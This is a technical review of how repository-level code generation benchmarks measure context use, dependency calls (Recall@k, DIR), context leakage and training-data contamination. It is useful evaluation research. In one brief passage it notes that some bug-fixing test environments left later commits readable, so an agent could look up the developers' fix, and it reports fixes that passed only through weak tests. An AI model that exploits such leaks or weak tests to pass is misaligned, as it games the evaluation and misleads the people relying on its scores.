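*ReCUBE* tests context use on a larger unit of code, a whole file. Its 366 tasks come from 20 Python repositories created after January 2025. Each task deletes a file's import lines and replaces the body of every function with an error, keeping the signatures and any descriptions. The model must restore the file using the related source files, the project's documentation and a list of required packages, which together average 71,000 tokens. More than half of the target files have no descriptions, so the model often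 has to work out a function's purpose from how other files use it.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the 10,785 tests, and the builders checked that the original files pass them. External tests, about 59% of the total, use the file as other parts of the project would. Internal tests check the file's private functions and implementation details. With all the context in one prompt, GPT-5 restored 37.57% of files well enough to pass every test. It passed all the external tests for 35.37% of files and all the internal tests for 45.65%. The other models also did worse on external tests, which suggests that fitting a file into its project is harder than getting its internal logic right.

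Besides the single-prompt and agent runs, the experiments include a single prompt with an instruction to reason step by step, and an agent with extra tools for finding related code. All four settings give access to the repository. Without a run that withholds it, we can't tell how much of GPT-5's 37.57% depends on the context. The missing descriptions probably make the files hard to guess, but the signatures remain, and most of the projects are tools built around language models, which share many patterns.

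The paper also examines whether agents did better when they opened more of the files that call the target's functions. Across all difficulty levels, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.01 for GPT-5 Mini and −0.11 for Qwen3-Coder. It was clearly positive only in the second-hardest quarter of tasks, at about 0.4 for both models. The researchers sorted the tasks by the models' own scores and left out every file with a score of 0% or 100%, so this positive result is narrow.

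The results with the extra tools are more persuasive, because these tools change what the agent does. They list the target's callers and similar files, let the agent search a map of the project, and check syntax. With them, GPT-5 Mini fully restored 38.78% of files, compared with 31.22% for the basic agent and 33.43% with everything in one prompt. Guiding the agent to relevant code evidently helped, although the syntax check may account for some of the gain.

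### Other explanations for the scores

The ceiling from EvoCodeBench can be calculated for any ablation with a no-context run. For each model, the table uses the highest score described above with ordinary context or retrieval.

| Benchmark and model | Without context | With context | Passes possible without context, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRG-Bench, GPT-4o | 6.4% | 28.9% | 22% |
| EvoCodeBench, GPT-4 | 7.27% | 20.73% | 35% |
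| RepoExec, GPT-4.1 mini | 21.58% | 43.55% | 50% |
| DevEval, GPT-4.1 mini | 19.72% | 31.91% | 62% |
| CoderEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 24.4% | 37.0% | 66% |
| PolyCodeEval, GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 71.7% | 68% |

A high figure in the last column can reflect ordinary programming rather than memorisation. About 74 of EvoCodeBench's 275 tasks are standalone functions, and all 20 of GPT-4's passes without context could be on these tasks. The same is true of DevEval and of CoderEval, where 84 tasks are standalone and Qwen passed 56 without context. MRG-Bench has the lowest share, probably in part because it is the only benchmark in the table built without standalone tasks.

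The six models that Li, Gao and Zhang tested passed between 4.7% and 8.6% of tasks without repository context. Each passing solution must have relied on a correct guess at the name of a repository function, a fresh implementation of that function's logic, or memorised details of the project. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test of memorisation is to ask a model to name a project's files without showing it the code.

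A gain from context can also have more than one explanation. On EvoCodeBench, GPT-4 scored slightly higher on standalone functions when it could see the local file. Those functions have no dependencies, so the file must have helped in some way other than showing dependencies. Li and colleagues suspect that it clarified the requirements. Nearby code can also show a format or an error message that the tests expect, which a model can copy without understanding the rest of the project.

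The kinds of error that disappear are a better guide to what the model used from the context. With Hydra, the smallest Qwen model made far fewer errors on RepoExec that involved nonexistent names or object members, and a larger proportion of its failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. This pattern would be expected if the model used the repository's definitions, but not if the context only made the requirements clearer.

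*Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* argues that its gains come mainly from retrieval rather than memorisation, because the models do much worse without the retrieved code. This argument works for solutions that a model can recall from the signature and description alone, since it could produce them with or without the retrieved code. It doesn't cover solutions that a model recalls only after the retrieved code reveals which project it is working on. The bug-fixing experiment with disguised repositories suggests that such cues matter.

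## Whether generated code calls the repository's own functions

A pass rate doesn't show whether a solution uses the project's existing code, so EvoCodeBench, DevEval and RepoExec also measure which repository functions, classes and variables appear in it. They compare the generated code with the developers' version, which can show when a model has rewritten an existing helper, something the tests can miss. But a model can score well by guessing or copying names, and the scores change a lot with the wording of the prompt.

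### Recall@k and the Dependency Invocation Rate

Li and colleagues use a measure called Recall@k. Let $R$ be the set of dependencies in the developers' solution, and $P_i$ the set in the i-th of k generated programs. Then

$$\text{Recall@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\max_{1 \le i \le k} \frac{|R \cap P_i|}{|R|}\right]$$

The metric measures the share of the dependencies in the developers' code that a generated program also uses. It takes the highest share among the k programs for each task and averages these values over the tasks. It is undefined for standalone functions, which have no dependencies.

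Hai and colleagues use the Dependency Invocation Rate (DIR) for RepoExec:

$$\text{DIR} = \frac{|D_g \cap D_s|}{|D_s|}$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of dependencies in the developers' solution, which RepoExec supplies in the prompt, and $D_g$ is the set of names in the generated code. For a single program, DIR is nearly the same fraction as recall, except that Li and colleagues' parser detects actual dependencies, while DIR only requires the name to appear.

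A parser turns code into a syntax tree with a separate node for each call and name. For GPT-4's line `cache_data_dir = _get_cache_data_dir()`, the tree has an assignment with a call on its right-hand side. The tool then looks for the called name's definition in the same file, or follows an import line to another file, and counts the name only if the repository defines it. If the two cache helpers are the only dependencies of `_cleanup_cache`, GPT-4's attempt has a recall of 0 without context and 1 with it.

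RepoExec's `maybe_future` task asks for a function that wraps a value in a future. The developers' version calls two helpers included in the prompt, `is_future` and `_create_future`. One instruction-tuned model (trained to follow requests) wrote code that passed without calling either.

| Step | Developers' version | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the value is already a future | `is_future(x)` | `isinstance(x, Future)` |
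| Convert other objects that Python can wait for | No such step | `asyncio.ensure_future(x)` |
| Make a new future to hold the value | `_create_future()` | `Future()` |

The model's code passed every test with a DIR of 0/2. A second model's code called `is_future` but built the new object itself, and it passed with a DIR of 1/2. The first model's code doesn't do quite the same job as the developers'. According to the description, the function handles only futures, but the model's extra step also converts other objects. The tests evidently didn't check this.

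### GPT-4's recall on EvoCodeBench

GPT-4's code called 21.58% of the dependencies used in the developers' code when the prompt contained only the function's signature and description, and 68.24% when the prompt also contained the rest of the file. The table compares GPT-4 with DeepSeek Coder, an open model with 33 billion parameters.

| Context in the prompt | GPT-4, Recall@1 | GPT-4, Recall@10 | DeepSeek Coder, Recall@1 | DeepSeek Coder, Recall@10 |
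|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.58% | 26.23% | 27.67% | 37.76% |
| Code above the function | 63.49% | 72.07% | 66.90% | 80.02% |
| Code above and below | 68.24% | 73.52% | 71.46% | 86.25% |

GPT-4 called about a fifth of the dependencies without seeing the file, so the gain of 47 percentage points is a better guide to what it took from the file than the 68.24% recall. A program can also call all the right functions and still get the logic wrong, and the pass rate with the same context was much lower than recall, at 20.73%.

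DeepSeek Coder had higher recall than GPT-4 in every row but passed fewer tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes the GPT models write self-contained code when they are given little of the project's code. Models trained only to continue code files are more likely to call functions that may not exist.

### Guessing or memory

Li and colleagues attribute the recall without context to inference from the description and guessing from naming conventions, neither of which requires knowledge of the particular repository. They don't report how many cases each explains.

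GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised these repositories, because they are newer than its training data. Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation with CDD, a method for detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark, and measured a leak ratio of only 2.18% for GPT-4. GPT-4 could still have memorised some of the code, because developers sometimes copy code from older repositories into new ones.

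DevEval's projects are older and more popular than EvoCodeBench's, so memory should help more there. Yet GPT-4's recall without context was only 16.85% on DevEval, compared with 21.58% on EvoCodeBench, and the other six models that Li and colleagues tested this way also had lower recall on DevEval. GPT-4's pass rate without context was higher on DevEval, at 17.40% compared with 7.27%. If GPT-4 had earned the extra passes by reciting the developers' solutions, the recited code would have called the developers' dependencies too, which should have raised recall. This is not a controlled comparison, since the two benchmarks have different tasks and different people wrote their task descriptions. It suggests that most of GPT-4's recall on EvoCodeBench comes from guessing, but it can't rule out memory in individual cases.

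### Calls copied from the same file

When the prompt included the local file, GPT-4's recall also rose for dependencies defined in other files, although the prompt included none of those files. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 had copied the calls from related functions in the local file. A file that imports a helper usually calls it, so the prompt contains the helper's name and an example of its use, but not its definition. Some copied calls raised recall even though their arguments didn't fit the new function and the code failed its tests. Higher cross-file recall is therefore weak evidence that a model can find and read other files.

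Copying may also explain part of the rise in GPT-4's recall when it was given retrieved code. With five functions in the prompt whose names were similar to the target's, recall rose from 21.08% to 45.14%, but the pass rate rose by only four points.

Models can also fail to use a definition that is in the prompt. In one DevEval task, GPT-3.5 had to write `connect_to_region` for boto, a library for Amazon's cloud services. The developers' version is a single line that calls `connect`, a function from another file. The prompt included the definition of `connect` nearly 900 lines earlier, but GPT-3.5 called `create_connection`, which doesn't exist. Li and colleagues blame the length of such prompts and the way they join pieces of different files.

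### RepoExec's three context sizes

Hai and colleagues supplied RepoExec's dependencies in three forms. The full context contains their complete code (an average of 363 tokens per prompt), the medium context only their signatures and descriptions (253 tokens), and the small context only their signatures (180 tokens). Apart from some extra names in import lines, the prompt contains only dependencies that the developers used. A model can therefore get a high dependency invocation rate (DIR) by using every dependency it is given, without having to choose among them.

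The table gives results for two base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

| Model | Measure | Full | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | Pass@1 | 38.65% | 32.96% | 35.66% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | DIR | 62.26% | 56.38% | 62.67% |
| StarCoder2-15B | Pass@1 | 27.77% | 18.70% | 23.27% |
| StarCoder2-15B | DIR | 60.57% | 39.28% | 53.49% |

The medium context gave worse results than the small one even though it has more information, probably because of the prompt's format. These prompts present the code as one continuous file, and in the medium context each helper has a signature and a description but no body, just like the target function. The models seem to have copied this pattern, and more than 31% of StarCoder2's functions were empty.

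CodeLlama called the helpers about as often when given only their signatures as when given their full code, but it passed fewer tasks with signatures alone. Seeing the code evidently helped it use the helpers correctly, which DIR doesn't measure.

Hai and colleagues conclude that base models pass more tests but often re-implement helpers, while instruction-tuned models call more helpers but sometimes write overcomplicated code that fails. However, in one of their own examples, `maybe_future`, the instruction-tuned model called fewer helpers. The scores also only partly support the conclusion. With the same plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral had a DIR of 59.83%, compared with 55.90% for the base version. WizardCoder, an instruction-tuned relative of CodeLlama, had 62.90%, almost the same as CodeLlama. The paper also cites larger gaps, of five and ten points, but there the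 instruction-tuned models got a prompt with explicit instructions and the base models got the plain one, so some of the difference must come from the prompt.

### The same model with a different prompt

Hai and colleagues gave nine instruction-tuned models two kinds of prompt, both with the full context. The plain prompt contains only code and ends with the target function's signature and description. The other prompt adds a request to write a Python function that solves "the following problem". The table shows six of the nine models.

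| Model | Pass@1, plain | Pass@1, instructions | DIR, plain | DIR, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.14% | 38.00% | 81.43% | 68.15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.29% | 32.29% | 74.75% | 53.34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.86% | 39.43% | 78.81% | 73.26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.00% | 41.71% | 80.35% | 62.58% |
| WizardCoder-13B | 34.31% | 26.20% | 62.90% | 67.32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 23.41% | 18.11% | 59.83% | 67.73% |

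With the instructions, GPT-4o's DIR fell by 13 points, though it passed about three more tasks. GPT-4o could call the helpers, because it had done so with the plain prompt. Its DIR was 21.6 points above Mixtral's with the plain prompt, but the gap was only 0.4 points with the instructions. DIR therefore measures how a model tends to write code for a particular prompt, and is a poor measure of its ability to use a repository.

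The results also weaken the paper's claim of a strong correlation between DIR and pass@1. Across the nine models, the correlation works out at about 0.68 with the plain prompt but only 0.18 with instructions. For six of them, changing the prompt moved DIR and pass@1 in opposite directions. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the relationship clearly depends on the prompt.

The paper's ranking of models is misleading on this point because it lists GPT-4o's DIR from the instruction prompt and GPT-4o-mini's from the plain one. This makes the smaller model appear to use dependencies more, but GPT-4o has the higher DIR when both models are given the same prompt, whether instruction or plain.

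Training can also raise DIR with little effect on correctness. When Hai and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder on functions shown together with their dependencies, its DIR rose from 58.67% to 69.80%, but its pass@1 rose only from 28.08% to 29.43%. Debugging with error messages improved correctness much more. Three rounds raised GPT-3.5's pass@1 from 27.04% to 41.97% and its DIR by more than seven points.

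### Hidden calls, valid alternatives and wrong uses

Python resolves some calls only when a program runs. The line `getattr(self, "clean_" + kind)()` builds a method's name from the value of `kind`, so a parser can't identify which method the line will call. Li and colleagues had two developers label the dependencies in 50 of GPT-4's programs by hand. The parser's recall figure differed from the developers' by 0.16 points. Missing one dependency out of three in a single program would change the average by 0.67 points, so the parser missed almost no dependencies that counted towards recall.

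Static analysis does less well in other evaluations. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites an average recall of about 70% for PyCG, a tool that maps the calls in Python programs, when its maps are compared with ones made by hand. Mapping a whole program is harder than listing the names in one short function, which may explain much of the difference. Explicitly dynamic code also seems to be rare. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found it in fewer than 3% of the functions relevant to its tasks.

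A more serious problem is that both measures count only the developers' choices as correct. A model's score falls if it calls a different helper that does the same job, or a higher-level function that calls the expected helpers itself, even though either could be good code. Unnecessary calls do not lower the score, because the formulas divide only by the number of dependencies in the developers' solution.

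A model can also call the right dependency and use it wrongly. One RepoExec task, from the workflow library Luigi, asks for a function that returns the configured version of the data-processing software Hadoop. The developers' version is `return hadoopcli().version.lower()`. An instruction-tuned model also used `hadoopcli().version`, but it used the value to choose which Hadoop command to build, then returned that command instead of the version. The code failed its tests but had a perfect DIR. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* nevertheless describes DIR as showing whether code "correctly invokes" the intended dependencies.

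### Stricter measures from 2026

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately record what an agent reads and what it calls. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks each, set in five Python libraries. In each chain, the agent's earlier code stays in the repository for the later tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the task descriptions, which never name the library functions to reuse. It also wrote reference solutions that call those functions.

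The reuse rate is the share of those functions that the agent's code also calls. Unlike the DIR formula, it excludes a function that the agent has redefined under the same name. Ma and colleagues also record whether the agent opened any of the function's code during the task. They flag a likely re-implementation when the agent doesn't call a function but calls at least 80% of the non-built-in functions on which that function relies.

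The best agent, built on DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, called 75.7% of the expected library functions, and the two built on GPT-5.6 Terra called about 62%. Agents often called functions they hadn't opened. In the fifth task of each chain, one of the GPT-5.6 Terra agents opened 30.7% of the expected library functions but called 57.2%, so it must have called at least 26.5% without opening them in that session. Ma and colleagues think that agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code, much as GPT-4 copied calls from the local file. The libraries are widely used, so memory from training could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

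By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one re-implementation, while pass rates had barely changed. In one case, the DeepSeek agent read a function it had written earlier, then rewrote the same logic in a 262-line file that passed all ten tests. The reference solution took 68 lines.

As with DIR, the prompt had a large effect on reuse. An agent built on Qwen3.7-plus called 67.8% of its own earlier functions when the prompt listed their interfaces and encouraged reuse. When the prompt contained their full source code without that encouragement, the agent called 29.2%. It solved a similar share of tasks in both cases, 30.4% with the first prompt and 27.7% with the second. RepoReuse also depends on a single reference solution for each task, so it can penalise a valid alternative.

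*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) measures duplication without a reference solution. It uses embeddings to compare functions added in pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with the project's existing functions. This can find a re-implemented helper even when the new code looks different, although similar embeddings don't prove that two functions do the same thing.

Recording calls while a program runs would catch those made through `getattr`. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) builds its call maps this way, but they include only the calls that the chosen inputs trigger. *FeatureBench* (2026) uses similar traces to construct its tasks. Neither benchmark uses traces to score whether newly written code calls the repository's helpers.

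Tests can also require a call to a particular helper. *ReCUBE* has tests that imitate how other files use the new code, but they check how that code behaves, not whether it calls a particular helper. A stricter test for `maybe_future` would temporarily replace `_create_future` with a version that returns a marked object, then check that the mark appears in the result. Both models' solutions would fail this test. It would also reject valid alternatives, so it makes sense only where skipping the helper is a fault. Skipping `_create_future` is a fault in `maybe_future` because the helper also cleans up the debugging record.

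## Answers that leak through the supplied repository

Context leakage occurs when the files supplied to a model contain something that a developer writing the function would not have had, usually code written after the function or the tests used to grade it. A model can then earn an invalid pass even if it works only from those files. For example, a test for `_cleanup_cache` would have to locate the cache folders to put junk in them. If the supplied files included that test, the model could copy how to find those folders, the one detail that the task description leaves out.

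Context leakage doesn't depend on the model's training data, so it can occur in a private repository or in one created last week. It happens because the builders of most benchmarks start from a recent copy of a project, and developers may have written much of the surrounding code after the target function.

### HumanEvo's rolled-back repositories

*HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by giving models the same tasks twice, once with the latest version of each project, which is the usual choice, and once with the version from just before its developers added the target function.

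The 400 tasks, half in Python and half in Java, come from merged pull requests in popular projects. Each pull request is based on a particular commit, or saved version of the project, so restoring that commit recovers the code from before the change. Zheng and colleagues collected more than 10,000 pull requests and kept those that added a function and at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

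They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of CodeLlama and two of DeepSeekCoder, and chose context in two ways. The first ranked snippets of the repository by Jaccard similarity to the function's description, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The second supplied the local file, either alone or with the files it imports, other files in its folder, or files with similar names. The table gives pass@1, averaged over three runs, for three of the seven models.

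| Model and language | Search, latest version | Search, rolled back | Local file, latest version | Local file, rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 34.5% | 26.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4, Java | 20.5% | 14.5% | 22.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B, Python | 31.0% | 25.0% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B, Java | 15.5% | 11.5% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, Python | 29.0% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
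| CodeLlama-7B, Java | 8.5% | 6.0% | 16.5% | 8.0% |

Every model scored lower on the rolled-back code with every method. Zheng and colleagues report inflation of 10.0% to 61.1%, calculated as the drop divided by the higher score. The largest relative drop was for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B on Java, which fell from 18.0% to 7.0% when given the local file and similarly named files. The smallest was for CodeLlama-34B on Python, which fell from 30.0% to 27.0%. The leak inflated the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

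The inflation was worst for functions that depend on code outside their own class, which are the ones repository-level benchmarks are meant to test. Rolling back the repository lowered scores on these functions by a relative average of 30.9%, compared with 14.0% for functions that depend only on their own class. Zheng and colleagues also took context from ten successive later versions of each project, and scores generally moved further from the rolled-back result as the project grew.

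One of their examples comes from Django. Developers committed the target function in January 2019, but the search returned a similar function from September 2022. The model wrote correct code with this later function in its prompt, so nobody can tell from that run whether it would have written correct code without it.

### Whether rolling back removes too much

Using the latest version can also hurt a model. In a second Django example, the repository contained a very similar function when the developer wrote the target in January 2015, but someone later deleted that similar function. A search of the latest version couldn't find it, and the model failed. GPT-3.5's Java results show both effects. It passed 20 tasks only with the latest version and 10 only with the rolled-back one. Some of these differences are probably chance variation between runs.

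Rolling back may also remove too much. A pull request can add several functions that call one another, and restoring the commit before it removes all of them, including helpers that the developer wrote alongside the target. If the pull request created a new file, the model has no local file. This could be one reason the Java scores with the local file fell so steeply. The difference between the two versions is therefore better treated as an estimate of the leak than an exact measure.

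The opposite mistake, supplying code that is too old, also misleads models. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 helper functions whose parameters had changed from one commit to the next, in Python projects such as Flask and Requests. When the prompt contained only the old version of the helper, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B called it in the old form in 15 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Neither model did so when given only the current version or no version. When the prompt contained both versions, the error was much rarer, whichever came first. The sample is small and the prompt told the models to use the retrieved code, but the result shows that a benchmark that rolls a repository back has to stop at the right commit.

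### Tests left in the searchable code

The clearest leak is a copy of the target function's tests in the repository. When Liu and colleagues compared DyCoder with earlier systems in 2026, they found that the released code of one of them, RepoScope, left these tests in the repository it searched. Search tools can find such tests easily because they often contain the target's name.

For their own comparison, Liu and colleagues hid the target function's signature and body in the repository, so the signature and description appeared only in the task prompt. They also barred every system from reading test files and non-code files. Excluding non-code files removes legitimate documentation, but also release notes that might describe the finished function.

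They didn't measure how much the tests had helped, and it can't be worked out from the published scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced RepoScope in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Generation with Call Chain-Aware Multi-View Context* and report that, with GPT-4o mini, it solved 93 of 207 CoderEval tasks (44.93%). In the DyCoder comparison, with the tests hidden, it solved about 83 of all 230 tasks (36.00%). The 23 extra tasks can't explain the whole drop, because RepoScope would still have scored 40.4% if it had solved the same 93 tasks and failed all the extra ones.

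On DevEval, however, RepoScope passed about 456 of 1,742 tasks in its own paper and about 466 of 1,825 with the tests hidden. The two papers also used different embedding models, which changes what the search finds. The leak may have inflated the CoderEval score, but there is no sign that it had much effect on DevEval.

### Callers and other traces

Even with the tests hidden, other code may still call the target function. Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025), in *SpecAgent*, treat this as leakage too, on the grounds that nobody calls a function before it exists. They also point out that removing the calls isn't enough. Suppose that the target is a function called `save`:

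```python
from target_file import save   # a script can delete this line
# saving to disk
save(y)                        # and this one
print("saved")
```

Together, the remaining comment and message show that a function for saving to disk belongs here. Ma, Koul and colleagues therefore had an AI agent edit each REPOCOD repository into a plausible earlier state, removing every trace of the target while keeping the rest of the code working.

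They used the cleaned repositories to test SpecAgent, which explores a project before the programmer starts writing. For each file, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepares nine blocks of retrieved information and three guesses at functions someone might add next. A smaller model then writes the target function with these blocks in its prompt. The table shows pass@1 with and without the traces.

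| Context from other files | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22% | 18.37% |
| SpecAgent, cleaned repository | 27.86% | 27.96% |
| SpecAgent, traces left in | 30.92% | 34.29% |

With traces of the missing function left in the repository, SpecAgent appears to add 14.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 15.9 for the larger one. With the traces removed, the first gain shrinks by about a fifth and the second by about two fifths. Some of that difference may come from timing, because the run with traces also gathered its context later, when the programmer was ready to write the function. The remaining gain may also be inflated, because Claude may know REPOCOD's popular projects from training and recall the missing function.

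Simpler tools got much less from the same uncleaned repositories. A keyword search raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.3 points, so leaks in other files can't have added much to that result. An agent can work out what a function must do from how other code uses it, and better agents will presumably get more out of any traces left in the repository.

Other researchers treat callers as legitimate context. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) introduces CallerEval, a benchmark of 263 functions that supplies an average of 4.22 real callers per function but excludes tests. Hu and colleagues go further and place the unfinished function inside the code that calls it. RepoScope also supplies callers, and removing them lowered its CoderEval score with DeepSeek-V3 from 59.42% to 55.56%.

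In an example from the RepoScope paper, the function `get_deprecated_args` has to return a dictionary of "options which deprecate others", but this description doesn't specify which option is the key and which is the value. A caller in the prompt loops over the result with `for deprecated, deprecates in`, and the variable names show which is which.

Whether code that calls the target function counts as a leak depends on the work the benchmark is meant to imitate. Programmers can consult callers when they rewrite an existing function or write the calling code first, but usually not when they add a new feature. A score obtained with callers is therefore a fair measure of the first two tasks, but it overstates how well a model would add a new feature.

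### Solutions stated in the issue

In bug-fixing benchmarks, the task description can give away the answer too. SWE-bench takes its descriptions from reports filed on GitHub, called issues, and some of them include the code for the fix. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025) compared 251 successful fixes by SWE-Agent, an agent running on GPT-4, with the developers' own. The issue or its comments gave or hinted at the solution for 84 of them (33.47%). An earlier version of the audit, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), didn't count indirect hints and found 82 (32.67%).

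Another 62 fixes were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place but passed because the tests were weak. Aleithan reports that excluding both groups cuts the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 4.58%. Part of that drop occurs because Aleithan audited only 251 of the agent's successes, which numbered about 286 on 2,294 issues, and the lower rate counts the other 35 as failures. If only the audited successes are counted, removing the 84 with leaked solutions would lower the rate from 10.9% to 7.3%.

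The audit also counts solutions that appear only in the comments, which SWE-bench's standard prompt leaves out. These can't have helped an agent that never saw them. *Agentless* (2024) checks only the descriptions, but for all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, solved or not. It finds the exact fix in 4.3% of them and the exact steps towards it in another 9.7%. Aleithan's figure of 38.89% for Lite is a share of only the 54 issues that the agent solved. Issues that contain their own solution are easier to solve, so they should be more common among solved issues than in Lite as a whole.

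A solution stated in the issue is less artificial than code from the future, since a developer working on the issue would have read the same text. Still, passing with a stated solution is poor evidence that the model found the bug or understood the surrounding code. Stated solutions can also mislead the model, since 5.0% of the Lite issues contain a proposed fix that differs from the one the developers adopted.

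Some test environments for bug-fixing have also left later commits readable in the repository's history, where an agent could look up the developers' solution.

### What to mask before measuring the gain

Training leakage can raise the score a model gets without context, which makes the gain from context look smaller. Context leakage raises only the score with context, so in an ablation the whole effect looks like legitimate use of the repository. Checking which helpers the generated code calls has the same weakness, because a later function that resembles the target may call the same helpers, and the model can copy those calls. A large gain from context is therefore evidence of legitimate use only after researchers have removed the leaks.

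| What to mask | What it can give away |
|---|---|
| The target's body, and any copies of it | The answer itself |
| Tests that use the target, with their data files | Inputs and expected results |
| Code that developers wrote after the target | Similar functions and the helpers they call |
| Later commits, branches and tags in the project's history | The developers' solution |
| Release notes, documentation and comments about the target | Its behaviour and parameters |
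| Solutions in the task description or attached comments | The fix, or the steps towards it |
| Callers, imports and lists of exported names, if the task imitates writing a new function | The target's purpose, inputs and outputs |
| Labels in the prompt that describe the experiment | Which code is current or relevant |

Restoring the repository to the commit before the target was added removes most of these leaks, though later commits must be deleted from the history separately. RepoCoder used a cruder method, hiding everything below the target in its file. But a function's position is a poor guide to its age, because developers often insert new functions above old ones, and this method leaves later code in other files visible.

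The last row of the table comes from a mistake that Weng and colleagues caught in their own work. Before their final experiment, they checked every part of the prompt that the models could see. They found that the labels on the retrieved snippets varied with the experimental condition and could have revealed which code was out of date. They replaced the labels with neutral ones, discarded the first results and reran the whole experiment.

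## Benchmark code in training data and how it is detected

A model may have learned a benchmark's code in training, even if the prompt hides the tests and later code. This training leakage is usually harder to check than context leakage because companies rarely publish their training data. Checking it involves three separate questions: whether the benchmark's code was in the training data, whether the model can reproduce it, and whether this changes the score. A model may be unable to reproduce a function it trained on, or may reproduce most of a solution and still fail the tests.

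### How benchmark code reaches the training data

Benchmark code enters training data most directly through crawls of public repositories. The StarCoder models were trained on 305 million files from The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub repositories dated 2015 to 2022. Such a collection probably contains the reference solutions of any benchmark built from popular projects of those years.

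In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for samples from 83 software engineering benchmarks and found several less obvious ways that benchmark code gets in. One is through copies of a project in other repositories. Of the 508 leaked samples in BigCloneBench, a set of duplicated Java code, 504 matched a single repository, apparently a copy of the search engine Elasticsearch in a personal account. Excluding the project's official repository would not have kept that code out of the training data.

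The published benchmark can also end up in the training data. All 40 exercises in QuixBugs, a small bug-fixing benchmark, leaked because someone put a copy on GitHub. Tutorials and discussions are a third source of leaks. Problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, turned up in 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names. The training data also included GitHub issues, from which SWE-bench takes its task descriptions.

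Benchmark code probably also enters training data through package archives. DevEval's projects all come from PyPI, where anyone can download package releases. Programmers also sometimes paste a whole library into their own repository. The search of StarCoder's data gives no estimate for PyPI itself, because that data came from GitHub. Models also train on text written by other models, which can include reworded benchmark problems, as Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalization or Memorization*.

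Deduplication leaves much of the benchmark code in the training data, because it normally keeps one copy of each file and the model can still learn from that copy. To remove a benchmark, developers have to compare the training data with the benchmark itself, so they can only remove benchmarks that already exist and that they think to check. A search for exact matches misses a copy if a comment or variable name has changed, or if the function is part of a larger file. StarCoder's developers removed matches with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short exercises, but Zhou and colleagues still found three HumanEval problems and four MBPP problems in the training data.

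The table lists five ways to look for leakage.

| Method | What researchers need | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The training data | Whether the benchmark's code, or a close copy, is there |
| CDD | Many answers to the same prompt | Whether the answers are unusually alike |
| Membership inference | Answers, token probabilities and reference solutions | How likely it is that the model trained on a sample |
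| Code overlap | An answer and the reference solution | How much of the answer matches the reference |
| Cross-Context Verification | Answers from separate sessions and the reference solution | Whether the model keeps giving the same answer, and how close it is to the reference |

### Searching StarCoder's training data

Checking every benchmark sample against every training file in the same language would take about 1.7 trillion comparisons, so Zhou and colleagues used a faster method, MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing. A program splits each text into overlapping pairs of tokens and condenses them into a short list of numbers, so that similar texts tend to have numbers in common. If two texts share a block of these numbers, the program calculates the Jaccard similarity of their token pairs and flags the two texts if the score is above 0.7.

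Two people then judged each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 1,950 of the 6,691 pairs as duplicates, including pairs with the same logic but different names. On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's samples had leaked, but QuixBugs alone accounts for more than half of that average.

The 83 benchmarks did not include DevEval, CoderEval or RepoExec, so the main evidence on repository-level function generation comes from EvoCodeBench. Of its 275 tasks, 18 (6.5%) had a match. The share was higher for two bug-fixing benchmarks, SWE-bench (8.7%) and SWE-bench Verified (10.6%).

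The EvoCodeBench result is surprising because its repositories date from October 2023 or later and StarCoder's data ends in 2022. The matching code must have existed elsewhere first. Li and colleagues note that different repositories often contain similar programs, such as logging functions, so a repository's creation date doesn't guarantee that all its functions are new.

The search could also have missed many matches, because StarCoder's training samples are whole files, while a benchmark sample may be a single function. If a function with 100 distinct token pairs appears word for word in a file with 2,000, their Jaccard similarity is 100/2,000, or 0.05, which is far below the threshold. Such a search finds a copied function only if the function makes up most of the file.

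Zhou and colleagues measured how leakage affects scores by comparing leaked and clean problems from APPS. StarCoder-7B had a pass@1 of 4.4% on the leaked test problems, 4.9 times its 0.9% on the others. The paper gives the leaked share of APPS as 10.8%, but 108 of 10,000 problems is 1.08%.

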